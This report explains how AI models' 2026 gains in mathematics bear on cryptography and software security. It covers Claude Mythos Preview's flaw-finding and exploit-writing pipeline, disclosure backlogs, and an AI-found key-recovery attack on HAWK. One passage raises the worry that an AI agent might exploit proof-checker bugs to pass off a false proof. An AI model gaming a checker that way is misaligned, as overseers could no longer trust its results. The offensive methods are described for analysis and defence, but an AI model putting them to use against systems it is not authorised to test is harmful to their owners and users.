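# What a sudden jump in AI mathematical ability means for cybersecurity

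## What security rests on and where mathematical reasoning enters

Cryptography uses mathematics to keep messages private and to check who sent them. It protects web browsing, online banking, messaging apps and the updates that computers install overnight. Cybersecurity, the broader work of keeping attackers out of computer systems, depends on cryptography and on a great deal of ordinary software behaving as its programmers intended. During 2026, AI models went from helping mathematicians with modest tasks to solving some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The same models were also good at finding flaws in software, and by the summer they were finding flaws in cryptographic algorithms too. How much this matters depends on what security rests on, which includes some beliefs that nobody has proved.

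### Problems that nobody has proved hard

When a browser opens a bank's website, it checks a digital signature to confirm that the site is genuine. The browser and the site then encrypt their traffic with a symmetric cipher, a method in which both hold the same secret key. The most widely used symmetric cipher is AES, a US standard since 2001. To agree on the secret key, they use public-key cryptography, a family of methods that let strangers exchange secrets or check signatures without first sharing a key. Each party publishes one key and keeps a mathematically related key private. Anyone with unlimited time could work out the private key from the public one, so the security of these methods depends on that calculation taking too long to be practical.

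Cryptographers call the belief that it does take too long a hardness assumption. Three families of problems carry most of the weight.

- Factoring. Multiplying 101 by 103 to get 10,403 takes a moment, and going back from 10,403 to the two primes takes rather longer. When the primes have about 300 digits each, as in the RSA encryption method, no published procedure finishes on an ordinary computer in any useful time.
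- Discrete logarithms. Multiply four 3s together, divide by 17 and keep the remainder: the answer is 13. Finding the "four" when given only the 13 is a discrete logarithm problem, and with numbers hundreds of digits long it looks hopeless. Elliptic-curve cryptography uses the same idea with repeated addition of points on a curve, which allows much shorter keys.
- Lattice problems. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Given an awkward description of the grid and some location in space, find the nearest grid point. In two dimensions a pencil will do, while in several hundred nobody knows a fast way.

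A large quantum computer, if someone builds one, would solve factoring and discrete logarithms quickly. Post-quantum cryptography is the set of public-key methods designed to withstand attacks by such a computer. Its main standards, ML-KEM for exchanging keys and ML-DSA for signatures, rely on structured lattices. These are grids with extra algebraic symmetry, which keeps the keys small but may also help attackers.

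Nobody has proved any of these problems hard. The pseudonymous writer benwr (2026) says in *Some background on the possibility of an impending cryptographic disaster* that there are basically no problems proved to be both easy to pose and difficult to solve in the way cryptography needs. *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (Pimpale, 2026) calls the assumptions under public-key encryption "shaky". A proof would also settle P versus NP, the best-known open question in computer science.

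The belief that these problems are hard rests on a track record instead of a proof. Able people have looked for fast methods of solving them for decades and have published none. This is real evidence that the problems are hard, but it also reflects the abilities of the people who searched. If a new searcher has different strengths, wider reading and far more time, the record is somewhat weaker evidence until that searcher has also tried and failed.

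Symmetric ciphers have not been proven secure either. But AES does not need to link a public key to a private one, so its designers could add rounds of scrambling (ten in the 128-bit version) until no pattern remained that anyone knows how to exploit. Designers of public-key methods cannot do this, because their methods depend on that link. A surprise in pure mathematics therefore threatens public-key methods more than it threatens AES.

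### Weak algorithms and faulty programs

Cryptography can also fail when the mathematics is sound. In April 2022 Oracle patched the part of Java that checks elliptic-curve signatures, because it had been accepting a pair of zeros as a valid signature on any message. This was an implementation flaw, a programming error in one piece of software. It didn't affect elliptic curves themselves or other programs that used them, and installing the patch fixed it.

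SIKE, a candidate in the competition for post-quantum standards run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), failed in a different way that same year. Researchers broke it completely in an hour on a laptop, using a theorem about elliptic curves that Ernst Kani had published in a pure mathematics paper in 1997. The weakness was mathematical. It was in the algorithm itself, so every correct program that used SIKE had it. If people had already adopted SIKE, they would all have had to move to another algorithm, because no patch could have fixed it.

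AI models now find flaws in both cryptographic algorithms and the code that implements them. The AI company Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that its model Claude Mythos Preview first found implementation flaws in several major cryptographic libraries, the shared code that other programs use to encrypt data. By July it had also found mathematical flaws in algorithms. A vendor can ship a patch for an implementation flaw in days, but replacing an algorithm across the internet takes years.

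### Counting the cost of an attack

Cryptographers state the strength of a scheme in bits of security. A scheme has n bits of security if the best known attack on it needs about 2^n operations, so each extra bit doubles the attacker's work. To see what the numbers mean, imagine an attacker with a machine that performs 10^18 operations a second, roughly the speed of the largest supercomputers. (This flatters the attacker, since a single step of a real attack usually takes many machine operations.)

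| Bits of security | Time at 10^18 operations a second |
|---|---|
| 64 | 18 seconds |
| 80 | about 14 days |
| 100 | about 40,000 years |
| 128 | about 10^13 years |

The last figure is several hundred times the age of the universe, and 128 bits is a common target for systems in use. If a new attack removes 28 of those bits, the scheme would still take about 40,000 years to break, but if it removes 48, the scheme would take only two weeks.

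So whether an improved attack is practical depends on the scheme's original security as well as the size of the improvement. Anthropic reports an attack on the smallest version of HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, that cut the expected work from 2^64 operations to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The same reduction against a 128-bit scheme would leave an attack requiring 2^102 operations, which nobody could carry out.

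Theorists classify an attack by how the computation it requires grows as keys get longer. They regard a scheme as broken in principle if that computation grows only like a fixed power of the key length n ("polynomial time") instead of multiplying with every few bits added ("exponential time"). But users care about how much computation an attack requires at the key length they actually have, and the theoretical classification can be a very poor guide to that.

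Suppose the best known attack on an invented scheme takes 2^(n/4) operations, where n is the key length in bits, so a 512-bit key gives 128 bits of security. Someone then publishes an attack that takes n^20 operations. At n = 4,096, the new attack reduces the work from 2^1024 operations to 2^240. At n = 512, however, it takes 2^180 operations, far more than the 2^128 needed for the old attack. The two attacks take equal work near n = 768, so the discovery has no immediate effect on the security of shorter keys.

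Suppose instead that the discovery brings 2^(n/4) down to 2^(n/8). The attack is still exponential, so a theorist would still call the scheme unbroken, but the 512-bit key's security has fallen from 128 bits to 64, which the table lists as 18 seconds of work. The HAWK result is similar in that the attack remains exponential, but HAWK's designers would have to double the key length to restore its security.

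Ignoring the n^20 attack would still be a mistake. If a later paper reduces the exponent from 20 to 12, the attack would take 2^108 steps at n = 512 and become the best one available. The cryptographer Ben-Sasson (2026) takes roughly this view in *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, written after Anthropic announced in late November an algorithm that could in theory solve some of the problems behind post-quantum methods. Ben-Sasson sees no immediate threat from the algorithm but thinks nobody should dismiss it.

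### What changed in 2026

In this report, a step-change is a rise in ability so fast that defenders who planned for the earlier pace have less time than they expected. A steep rise that everyone had foreseen and prepared for would not count.

The earlier pace is easy to document. In April 2026 Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* described models that saved mathematicians weeks of work and produced publishable results, and judged that no single one of those results was "a world-beating breakthrough". Then came these:

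- 20 May: a model from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture on unit distances, which concerns how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. According to OpenAI (2026), this was a general-purpose model with no special training for mathematics.
- July: Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5 had resolved the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing question in algebra.
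- 8 September: OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a solution to one of the seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each. About 10,000 AI agents working together found it in 88 hours.
- 6 October: OpenAI released more than 300 results at once.
- 20 November: Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are spread.

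This advance came sooner than forecasters expected. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that superforecasters, people with strong records at prediction, had put the chance of another Millennium problem being solved by the end of the year at 10%. The mathematician Terence Tao had speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might arrive in 2050. OpenAI was also struck by the pace, and wrote in September of a "step change in performance" in the internal model it was training.

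However, proving a famous theorem is not the same as finding an attack, and the most famous of these, the Riemann hypothesis, is the least useful to an attacker. Its proof changes "nothing at all" for cryptography, Sophie Schmieg wrote in Key Material's *The Riemann hypothesis and cryptography* (2026). Mathematicians had assumed for decades that the hypothesis was true, and anyone with a code-breaking method that worked only if it was true could have run the method and checked the result without waiting for a proof.

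The unit distance result deserves more attention in security because hardness assumptions could be overturned in the same way. For almost 80 years most experts believed that arrangements based on a square grid were about as good as possible, largely because nobody had found anything better. The model found a better arrangement using deep tools from algebraic number theory, a subject few people had connected with the question. A hardness assumption is also a belief that no better method exists, supported by a long run of failed attempts. SIKE, for example, was broken using a theorem from an unexpected area of mathematics.

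The Navier–Stokes result shows a different strength, the ability to finish a strategy that other people began. The proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can break down under a smooth outside force. Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* noted that many experts think of the problem without any such force, a gap that Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster closed in November. The strategy came from two mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had carried it most of the way, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains, and the agents finished it. Cryptanalysis, the search for ways to break or weaken cryptographic algorithms, has a large literature of partial attacks that such a system could try to finish.

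The Navier–Stokes result cost several million dollars in computing, by the estimate of OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck. A month later, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reported that the average result in the October release took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Most of these results came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026). Published counts vary, partly because OpenAI sorted its papers into groups. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) gives 722 papers in 372 groups, from about 4,000 problems, or roughly one group for every eleven problems. A similar success rate could still be useful to an attacker who has many possible targets and needs to succeed against only one.

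In *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes*, Birch (2026) found it striking that none of the October papers dealt with cryptography. The list alone doesn't show whether the model failed at such problems, was never given them, or solved some that OpenAI withheld. Birch also reports a rumour that AI companies had begun quietly testing whether their internal models could break important protocols. By then, some of the world's leading cryptographers were worried, according to The Information's *OpenAI's Math Breakthroughs Rattle Cryptography Leaders*.

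The direct evidence of a sudden jump in cryptanalysis comes from July. Anthropic wrote that "in just one year" language models had gone from failing on even the most basic ciphers to finding flaws that years of expert review had missed. Anthropic sells these models and has a commercial interest in the claim, but the HAWK attack came with demonstration code, so the evidence that a model found such a flaw does not depend on the company's word. The model needed about 60 hours to find the attack, while HAWK had been through two rounds of public review over two years. A review process that relies on two years of human attention to expose a weak design was planned for the earlier pace of cryptanalysis.

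### Three routes from mathematics to security

Mathematical skill can be used in security to attack the mathematics of an algorithm, find flaws in code, and prove code correct. The first of these, cryptanalysis, is itself mathematics. The other two look more like engineering but use closely related reasoning. For example, a program may be claimed never to write outside its own memory, whatever input it receives. An input that makes it do so is a counterexample to that claim and a security flaw. Formal verification, a computer-checked proof that a program meets a precise written specification, establishes that no such input exists. A model that can sustain a long argument and notice the one case it fails to cover has most of what is needed both to find flaws and to prove code correct.

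All three routes also suit AI because success is easy to recognise. OpenAI said mathematics is a good testbed for reasoning partly because the problems are precise and a person or machine can check a proposed proof. Attacks are even easier to check. Anthropic's researchers tested one on a shortened version of a cipher called LEA by choosing a random key and seeing whether the attack recovered it. An exploit for a software flaw works if it gets control of the test machine. If a proof is written in the language Lean, a computer can check every step.

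When a program can check proofs, an AI system can make thousands of bad attempts and discard them without anyone having to read them. The mathematician Ernest Ryu had to "play the role of the verifier" himself, he told Quanta Magazine, when he used ChatGPT in October 2025 to settle a question in optimization that had been open for 42 years. The model kept producing incorrect proofs, and Ryu had to read each one, keep the sound parts and feed them back.

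The biggest gap in the checking is that many attacks are impractical to run. The same July announcement included an improved attack on a version of AES weakened from ten rounds to seven. It would require the victim to encrypt 2^105 messages of the attacker's choosing, which is too many for anyone to test. The model took about a week to find the method, and two researchers then took nearly a month to become confident that it was right. Slow checking is a problem because theoretical attacks give defenders early warning, while attacks that can be confirmed at once by running them already work.

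Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a given formal statement, but people still have to make sure that the statement expresses what they meant. This was manageable for the Riemann hypothesis. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, explains that experts had already vetted a formal version in Lean's mathematical library, and that two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that version. Most software has no such vetted statement, so someone has to write down what "secure" means for each program. If that specification is wrong, a proof of it will still pass every check.

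The checker is also software, so it can have bugs. AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026, and *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a short spike of them in Lean's core and in other proof checkers. Some people began to wonder if an AI agent might exploit such a bug to pass off a false proof, though Breitner has not seen one try without being told to. One remedy is to use many checkers, including some that have themselves been proved correct. Andrew Sutherland of MIT ran several on the Riemann proof the day it was released, and *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that two independently written checkers accepted it in full.

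A model that breaks a cipher has shown that the cipher is weak, but if it works for a week and finds nothing, no checker can confirm that the cipher is strong. The model may have given up early, or next year's model may succeed. Failed searches by AI will be some evidence of hardness, as failed searches by people always have been, but they won't prove the hardness assumption.

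## Finding and exploiting software flaws: Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic had not trained this general-purpose model specifically for security work, but general gains in coding and reasoning had made it very good at finding zero-days, which are software flaws unknown to the people who could fix them. It could also write exploits, the programs that use a flaw to carry out an attack. About 50 organisations that maintain important software got early access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so they could search their own code before attackers had a similar tool.

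The most detailed account, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), comes from the company's own staff and covers about a month of testing. They could discuss only a handful of flaws because maintainers had fixed less than 1% of those the model had found. For some of the others, they published hashes of their reports, digital fingerprints that will let outsiders check later that the reports existed in April.

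### From reading code to a confirmed flaw

The researchers put each program and its source code in an isolated container with no internet connection. They then gave the model a prompt that amounted to a request to find a security flaw. The search went roughly like this:

1. Choose where to look. The model rated every file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain an interesting flaw. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, and a file that interprets raw data from the internet gets a 5. Separate copies of the model then took different files, so that they wouldn't all report the same bug.
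2. Form a hypothesis. Each copy read the code and looked for something that might go wrong, such as an assumption that the programmer had made and the code did not enforce.
3. Test it. The model ran the program, added debugging output where that helped, and dropped or revised the hypothesis.
4. Confirm it. For errors in handling memory, a tool called AddressSanitizer raises an alarm when a program touches memory that it shouldn't. Another copy of the model then judged whether the flaw mattered, and human experts checked the most severe ones before anyone told the maintainers.

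Most of the mathematical reasoning is in forming the hypothesis. One example is the oldest flaw in the launch post, a 27-year-old bug in the operating system OpenBSD, which its developers have since fixed. Part of OpenBSD's networking code would crash the machine if a certain number were both below one value and above a larger one. The crash looked impossible because no number can be both.

However, these numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. To decide which of two numbers comes first, the code takes the shorter way round the dial. By that rule, half past seven comes before one o'clock, which is five and a half hours later, but also after two o'clock, which is five and a half hours earlier. The rule works when all the numbers are close together, as they are in normal traffic. But the code checked only one end of a range supplied by the other computer, so an attacker could set the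 other end to a number on the far side of the dial.

The programmers had assumed that a certain case could not happen, which was true only under a condition that the code did not enforce. A mathematician would recognise this as relying on a lemma without checking its conditions. The model had to notice the missing condition and construct a counterexample, much as a referee does with a faulty proof. Testing the counterexample is more like ordinary engineering, and far quicker than refereeing, because it only requires running the program to see whether it crashes.

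Some flaws can't be tested this way. A login page that lets in the wrong person doesn't touch forbidden memory, so it triggers no automatic warning. To find the flaw, the model has to work out what the code was supposed to do and compare that with what it does. Carlini and colleagues found Mythos Preview reliable at this too, but confirming its reports was no longer almost automatic.

### Old flaws in well-tested software

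The model found flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Three of the flaws the researchers could describe had gone undetected for a long time in code that many people had examined.

| Software | Age of flaw | What an attacker could do | Cost or time of the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD, an operating system common in firewalls | 27 years | Crash a machine from a distance | Under $20,000 for 1,000 runs |
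| FreeBSD, an operating system for servers | 17 years | Take full control of a file server over the internet | Several hours |
| FFmpeg, a library that plays video | 16 years | Crash the program, and probably little else | About $10,000 for several hundred runs |

The run that found the OpenBSD flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. The 1,000 runs also produced several dozen other findings, so each finding cost a few hundred dollars on average.

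The FFmpeg case helps explain why earlier tools had missed so much. Programmers test FFmpeg heavily by fuzzing, or feeding it millions of randomly generated files and watching for crashes. This flaw appears only when a video frame has more than 65,000 slices, and real frames have only a handful. A random file is very unlikely to contain such a frame, but someone reading the code who notices that two parts of it store the slice number in different sizes can work out that such a frame would cause trouble.

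Other organisations soon reported large numbers too. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in the Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. In March, *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) had reported that Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, found 22 flaws in an earlier version of Firefox in two weeks. The project's partners together had found more than 10,000 flaws that they or the model rated high or critical.

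### From a flaw to a working attack

Earlier models could already find flaws. The larger jump was in exploiting them, and Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that this concerned them most. A month before the launch, Anthropic had described Opus 4.6 as far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. Opus turned its own Firefox findings into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times.

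Details in the system card, the technical report that Anthropic published with the model, make that figure less dramatic. The test left out the sandbox, a barrier that real browsers put around web pages to contain an attack. Almost all of the 181 successes also relied on the same two bugs. Mythos Preview still beat the older models after the researchers removed those bugs. Overall, it could exploit four distinct bugs, while Opus could exploit only one, and not reliably.

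The operating system results are harder to discount. Mythos Preview found the FreeBSD flaw and wrote a complete exploit for it with no human help after the first request. On Linux, it produced nearly a dozen exploits by chaining two, three or four flaws that would have been of little use alone. These exploits gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. But several thousand scans produced no working remote attack on Linux, because the system's layers of defence blocked the attempts.

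The model was also good at exploiting flaws that were already public. The researchers gave it a list of 100 known Linux flaws from 2024 and 2025. It picked 40 that looked exploitable, and more than half of its attempts on those succeeded. One of the most complicated exploits took less than a day and cost under $2,000. A skilled researcher used to need days or weeks for each flaw, and administrators relied on that delay when deciding how soon to install updates. This makes the result a step-change in the sense used here, even though the individual techniques were familiar.

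Outside testers reported that Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert more than ten hours, though nobody was defending the network. But it failed in a simulation of industrial control equipment, and it found no new way to escape a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox.

Some people doubted that the model was special. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Schneier called the launch a fantastic PR move and said it was "just not true" that Mythos found flaws better than other models. Epoch AI, a research group, traced part of the disagreement to there being two versions of Mythos. Some benchmark results came from an early version that was about level with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while the version that partners received in April was much better than GPT-5.5 at developing exploits. Schneier and Epoch could both be right,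 since he was writing about finding flaws and Epoch was comparing how well the models exploit them.

### Flaws in cryptographic libraries

Some of the implementation flaws that Mythos Preview found in cryptographic libraries were about as severe as such flaws get. One was in wolfSSL, a library that billions of devices use. The model built an exploit that could forge certificates, the signed documents a browser uses to check that it has reached the real website. An attacker could have used it to run a fake bank site that looked genuine. wolfSSL's developers have fixed the flaw.

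Anthropic (2026) lists more of these flaws on a public dashboard. Botan, another library, had a flaw that let an attacker bypass certificate checks completely. Another entry is for wolfSSL, whose code for a less common elliptic-curve signature scheme accepted a pair of zeros as a valid signature. Oracle had patched the same kind of mistake in Java four years earlier. A model that has read about the Java case can look for the same mistake in every other library, which few human reviewers would have the patience to do.

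An entry for the libgcrypt library describes a memory error in its code for the post-quantum standard ML-DSA. Organisations that move to post-quantum cryptography to avoid a possible mathematical weakness have to install a lot of new code, and people have had less time to find its bugs.

### Programs without published source code

All these examples are open-source programs, whose code anyone can read. Many companies publish only the compiled program, a long series of machine instructions that people find very hard to follow. This secrecy slowed skilled attackers down a good deal but never kept them out.

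Carlini and colleagues had Mythos Preview reconstruct plausible source code from compiled programs, search that code for flaws, and check each flaw against the original program. They found flaws this way in closed-source browsers and operating systems, including some in phone firmware that gave them full control of the device.

The task suits AI agents because they can check their work against the original program. The same method should work on the software in a router or a medical device. It should also help attackers see what a vendor's latest update changed, and therefore what was wrong before. Companies that relied partly on secret source code for protection should probably assume that a determined attacker can reconstruct it.

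### Other models, the PHP flaws and attackers

OpenAI soon had models with similar abilities. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) reported in June that the company's models had found critical flaws in major browsers, FreeBSD and Linux, and had written patches for them. In August, Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026) described two flaws in the Chrome browser that OpenAI's researchers had found with a specialised model. Together, the flaws could let an attacker escape the browser's sandbox, and Google has fixed them. OpenAI judged that a related model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was better at helping people find and fix flaws than at carrying out whole attacks reliably. Even so, OpenAI traced an intrusion involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model it had been testing.

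The most serious public case so far came on 21 October 2026. The maintainers of PHP, the programming language behind roughly 70% of websites, released an emergency update for two flaws that could let an attacker take over a web server. Every PHP version from the past decade had at least one of the flaws, according to the security firm Wiz (Krebs, 2026, *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today*). Governments took some of their websites offline while they installed the fix.

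Researchers had known about the underlying bugs since 2024. *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that nobody fixed them at the time because nobody could exploit them. In 2026 the security firm Calif tried again with GPT-5.6 Sol and had working exploits within two weeks, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws*. Large software projects keep long lists of bugs once judged harmless. Some of those judgements depended on how much effort an attacker would be willing to put in, and now need to be reviewed.

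Coordinated disclosure, telling those who can fix a flaw before telling the public, worked fairly well here. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes two months of private work with PHP's maintainers and companies such as Cloudflare, which prepared protections in advance. Whittaker had expected mass break-ins after the announcement, but none came.

*Black October* (Scribner, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that "to our knowledge, frontier AI found these vulnerabilities before attackers did". But Amazon detected some exploitation before the public announcement. Whittaker thinks those attackers either stole the details or found the flaws independently. Nobody has established which they did, or whether they used AI.

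There is better evidence for what happened afterwards. On the day of the update, a researcher at the security company watchTowr saw attackers trying out tools they had written with AI. None had succeeded by then, according to Greig (2026), in *Hundreds of websites taken offline as concern grows over two PHP vulnerabilities*. The PHP case is therefore evidence that attackers used AI to write tools for a known flaw, but not that they used it to discover new ones. Scribner reports that security professionals called that month's run of break-ins, leaks and outages "Black October", but the article does not show that AI caused most of them.

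### Whether defenders gain by searching first

The case for giving defenders early access is that they can search their own code with the best model before attackers can get one, and so fix the flaws in time. This assumes that they can fix flaws about as fast as the model finds them, and so far they have been much slower.

*Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded the dashboard's counts for open-source software in May. These can be compared with the counts for November.

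| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be fixed | 97 | 629 |
| Reported and not known to be fixed | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a known fix doubled, from 6% to 12%, while the number without one tripled. Between the two dates Anthropic sent maintainers about 150 reports a week, and they fixed about 23. At that pace they would need nearly four years to clear the November backlog, even if no more reports arrived. (The true position is probably somewhat better, because Anthropic misses some fixes and some of the reports were only days old.)

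By November the models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94% of those as real.

Maintainers are less impressed by the findings than this percentage suggests. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) looks at findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated for severity. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated fewer that severe, though still about half (51.3%). At curl, a data transfer tool that runs on billions of devices, five reported findings yielded one real vulnerability. Garrity also noticed that the dashboard showed 421 fixes at the time, while Anthropic's more detailed ledger showed 202.

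Stenberg (2026), curl's lead developer, says in the talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports* that each vulnerability report takes hours to days to assess, while the fix is usually quick once somebody has confirmed the problem. Curl had stopped paying rewards for bug reports in February because so many were AI-generated nonsense. Later reports were mostly competent, and they took longer to assess because nobody could dismiss them at a glance. In a survey described in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026), maintainers of large projects ranked burnout as their top concern. Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

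A backlog of unfixed flaws matters because an attacker needs only one that works. Suppose a program's maintainers have fixed 90% of its flaws, and attackers find ten of the original flaws at random. The chance that all ten have been fixed is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the attackers still get in about two times out of three. If the maintainers have fixed 99%, the attackers' chance drops below 10%. Most of the benefit of searching first therefore comes from fixing the last 10% of flaws. Real maintainers do better than this because they fix the worst flaws first, and because an attack that needs several flaws fails if any one of them has been fixed.

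Attackers and defenders often seem to find the same flaws. Calif and Wiz both found the PHP flaws, and Garrity counted 18 of Anthropic's findings that maintainers had fixed before Anthropic reported them. This overlap is partly encouraging for defenders, because each fix probably removes a flaw that an attacker would have found. But it also means that attackers may already know some of the thousands of flaws in the queue.

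A published fix makes a system that nobody updates less safe, because it shows attackers where the flaw is. PHP's maintainers, for example, no longer issue fixes for version 8.1 or anything older, although websites still run those versions. Some projects create the same problem when they repair a flaw in their working copy of the code but forget to repair the version that people have installed. According to Bressers (2026), in *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, these gaps used to be very hard to find and are now very easy. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that even private fixes may leak, since AI agents can turn small public clues about a flaw into a working exploit.

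Carlini and colleagues concede most of this for the near term but still expect defenders to win eventually. They point to fuzzing, which also worried people when it was new because attackers could use it. Attackers did, but it became a standard defensive tool and made software safer. They also argue that developers will in time run these models on new code before releasing it, so many flaws will never reach an attacker. This gives defenders a built-in advantage, because attackers can't search a program before it ships. Formal verification could take the idea further.

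Some evidence already suggests that flaws can be fixed faster when the people who receive the reports own the code and are paid to maintain it. In three weeks, companies using an Anthropic product called Claude Security patched more than 2,100 flaws in their own software with a publicly available model. By the same date, open-source maintainers, many of them volunteers, had fixed 75 of the 530 most serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Better reports may help these maintainers too. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a November pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft cut thousands of raw AI findings down to 99 checked reports for six projects.

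But somebody still has to read those 99 reports. The PHP Foundation has said that bug reports are increasing while its number of contributors stays about the same. *The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source* (Quintin, 2026) argues that companies that depend on open-source software should contribute both money and people. Without them, it could be a long time before defenders win for much of the software that the internet runs on.

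## New attacks on HAWK and on weakened AES

After finding flaws in programs, Claude Mythos Preview found weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms. Anthropic published two of these results on 28 July 2026. One roughly halves the strength of HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and the other speeds up an attack on a weakened version of AES. Neither affects any system in use. But the model produced most of the mathematics in both, and experts had already studied HAWK for four years and AES for more than 25.

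### The puzzle behind a HAWK key

HAWK is a fast digital signature scheme whose signatures take only 555 bytes and which needs only whole-number arithmetic. NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026) announced that HAWK was one of nine schemes to reach the third round of a US competition for additional post-quantum signatures on 14 May 2026, after 18 months of evaluation. The Hacker News (2026) reported that it was the only one of the nine based on lattices.

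HAWK's security rests on the difficulty of the lattice isomorphism problem, which is to find the rotation that turns one lattice into another. HAWK's lattice is publicly known to be a square grid in a very large number of dimensions. The user picks a set of arrows that generate the grid and keeps their directions secret. The public key gives only the lengths of the arrows and the angles between them. To forge signatures, an attacker has to find arrows in the grid that fit those lengths and angles.

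In two dimensions this is easy. Suppose the secret arrows point to (2, 1) and (3, 2). The public key is then three numbers: the squared lengths, 5 and 13, and the dot product, 8, which fixes the angle. The attacker knows that a square grid contains arrows of length 1, and looks for combinations of the two arrows that are that short. Twice the first minus the second works, because its squared length is 4×5 − 4×8 + 13 = 1. Twice the second minus three times the first also works. The attacker can call these short arrows (1, 0) and (0, 1) and write down the secret ones. (Naming them the other way round gives (1, 2) and (2, 3), a mirror image that would sign just as well.)

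HAWK-512, the smaller of the two versions meant for real use, has a grid with 1,024 dimensions. The best general method of attack repeatedly looks for the shortest arrow in smaller blocks of the grid. By a common estimate, one search in a block of β dimensions takes 2^(0.292β) operations, so halving β would halve the exponent. HAWK's designers calculated that an attacker would need blocks of 452 dimensions, or about 2^132 operations for each search.

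### How a symmetry shrinks the search

An automorphism of a lattice is a symmetry, such as a rotation or reflection, that moves every grid point onto a grid point. A square grid has many of these, but the attacker sees only the public description of the arrows and must describe a symmetry in those terms, which normally requires the secret. HAWK's algebra reveals a few symmetries, which cryptographers call trivial because they don't help the attacker. Any other automorphism is called nontrivial.

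Folding a sheet of graph paper along a grid line shows why a symmetry would help an attacker. The points on the crease stay where they are and form a grid with half as many dimensions, a line instead of a plane. An attacker who knows the fold can look for short arrows on the crease alone. Similarly, van Gent and Pulles (2025), in *HAWK*, proved that knowing one nontrivial automorphism of the real scheme would at least halve the rank of the puzzle, and so halve the bits of security. Pulles (2025), one of HAWK's own designers, presented this at a NIST conference that September. It did not count as an attack, because nobody knew how to find such a symmetry from a public key.

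HAWK had already "dodged two bullets", as Pulles put it on a slide. An older algorithm solves the puzzle for single rows of HAWK's type of number, but HAWK uses pairs. A newer algorithm handles pairs, but only in number systems that HAWK avoids.

Mythos Preview found a way to get the missing symmetry. The technical paper, by Straznickas and Weis, in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, describes a method that works roughly like this, where n is the number in the version's name:

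1. The entries in a HAWK key are polynomials in a symbol ζ. Imagine flipping the sign of every odd power of ζ in the secret key, and call the matrix that turns the original key into the flipped one V. The attacker can't compute V directly, but V has to satisfy certain linear equations, and their coefficients come from the public key.
2. The whole-number solutions of those equations form a new lattice with n dimensions, half as many as the original. V is one of its shortest arrows.
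3. An algorithm that Léo Ducas, another of HAWK's designers, published in 2023 can find those arrows using blocks of only n/2 + 1 dimensions. HAWK-256 has 258 of them, and a quick parity test picks out V and its negative.
4. V supplies the nontrivial automorphism, so the method of van Gent and Pulles now recovers a key that signs as well as the original.

Earlier attacks of this kind used a different flip, complex conjugation, which would give a lattice with 3n/2 dimensions here. Straznickas and Weis know of no earlier attack that tried any other flip.

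| Version | Block dimension, before and after | Cost of one search | Cost of the whole attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | 211 → 129 | 2^62 → 2^38 | A few hours on one server |
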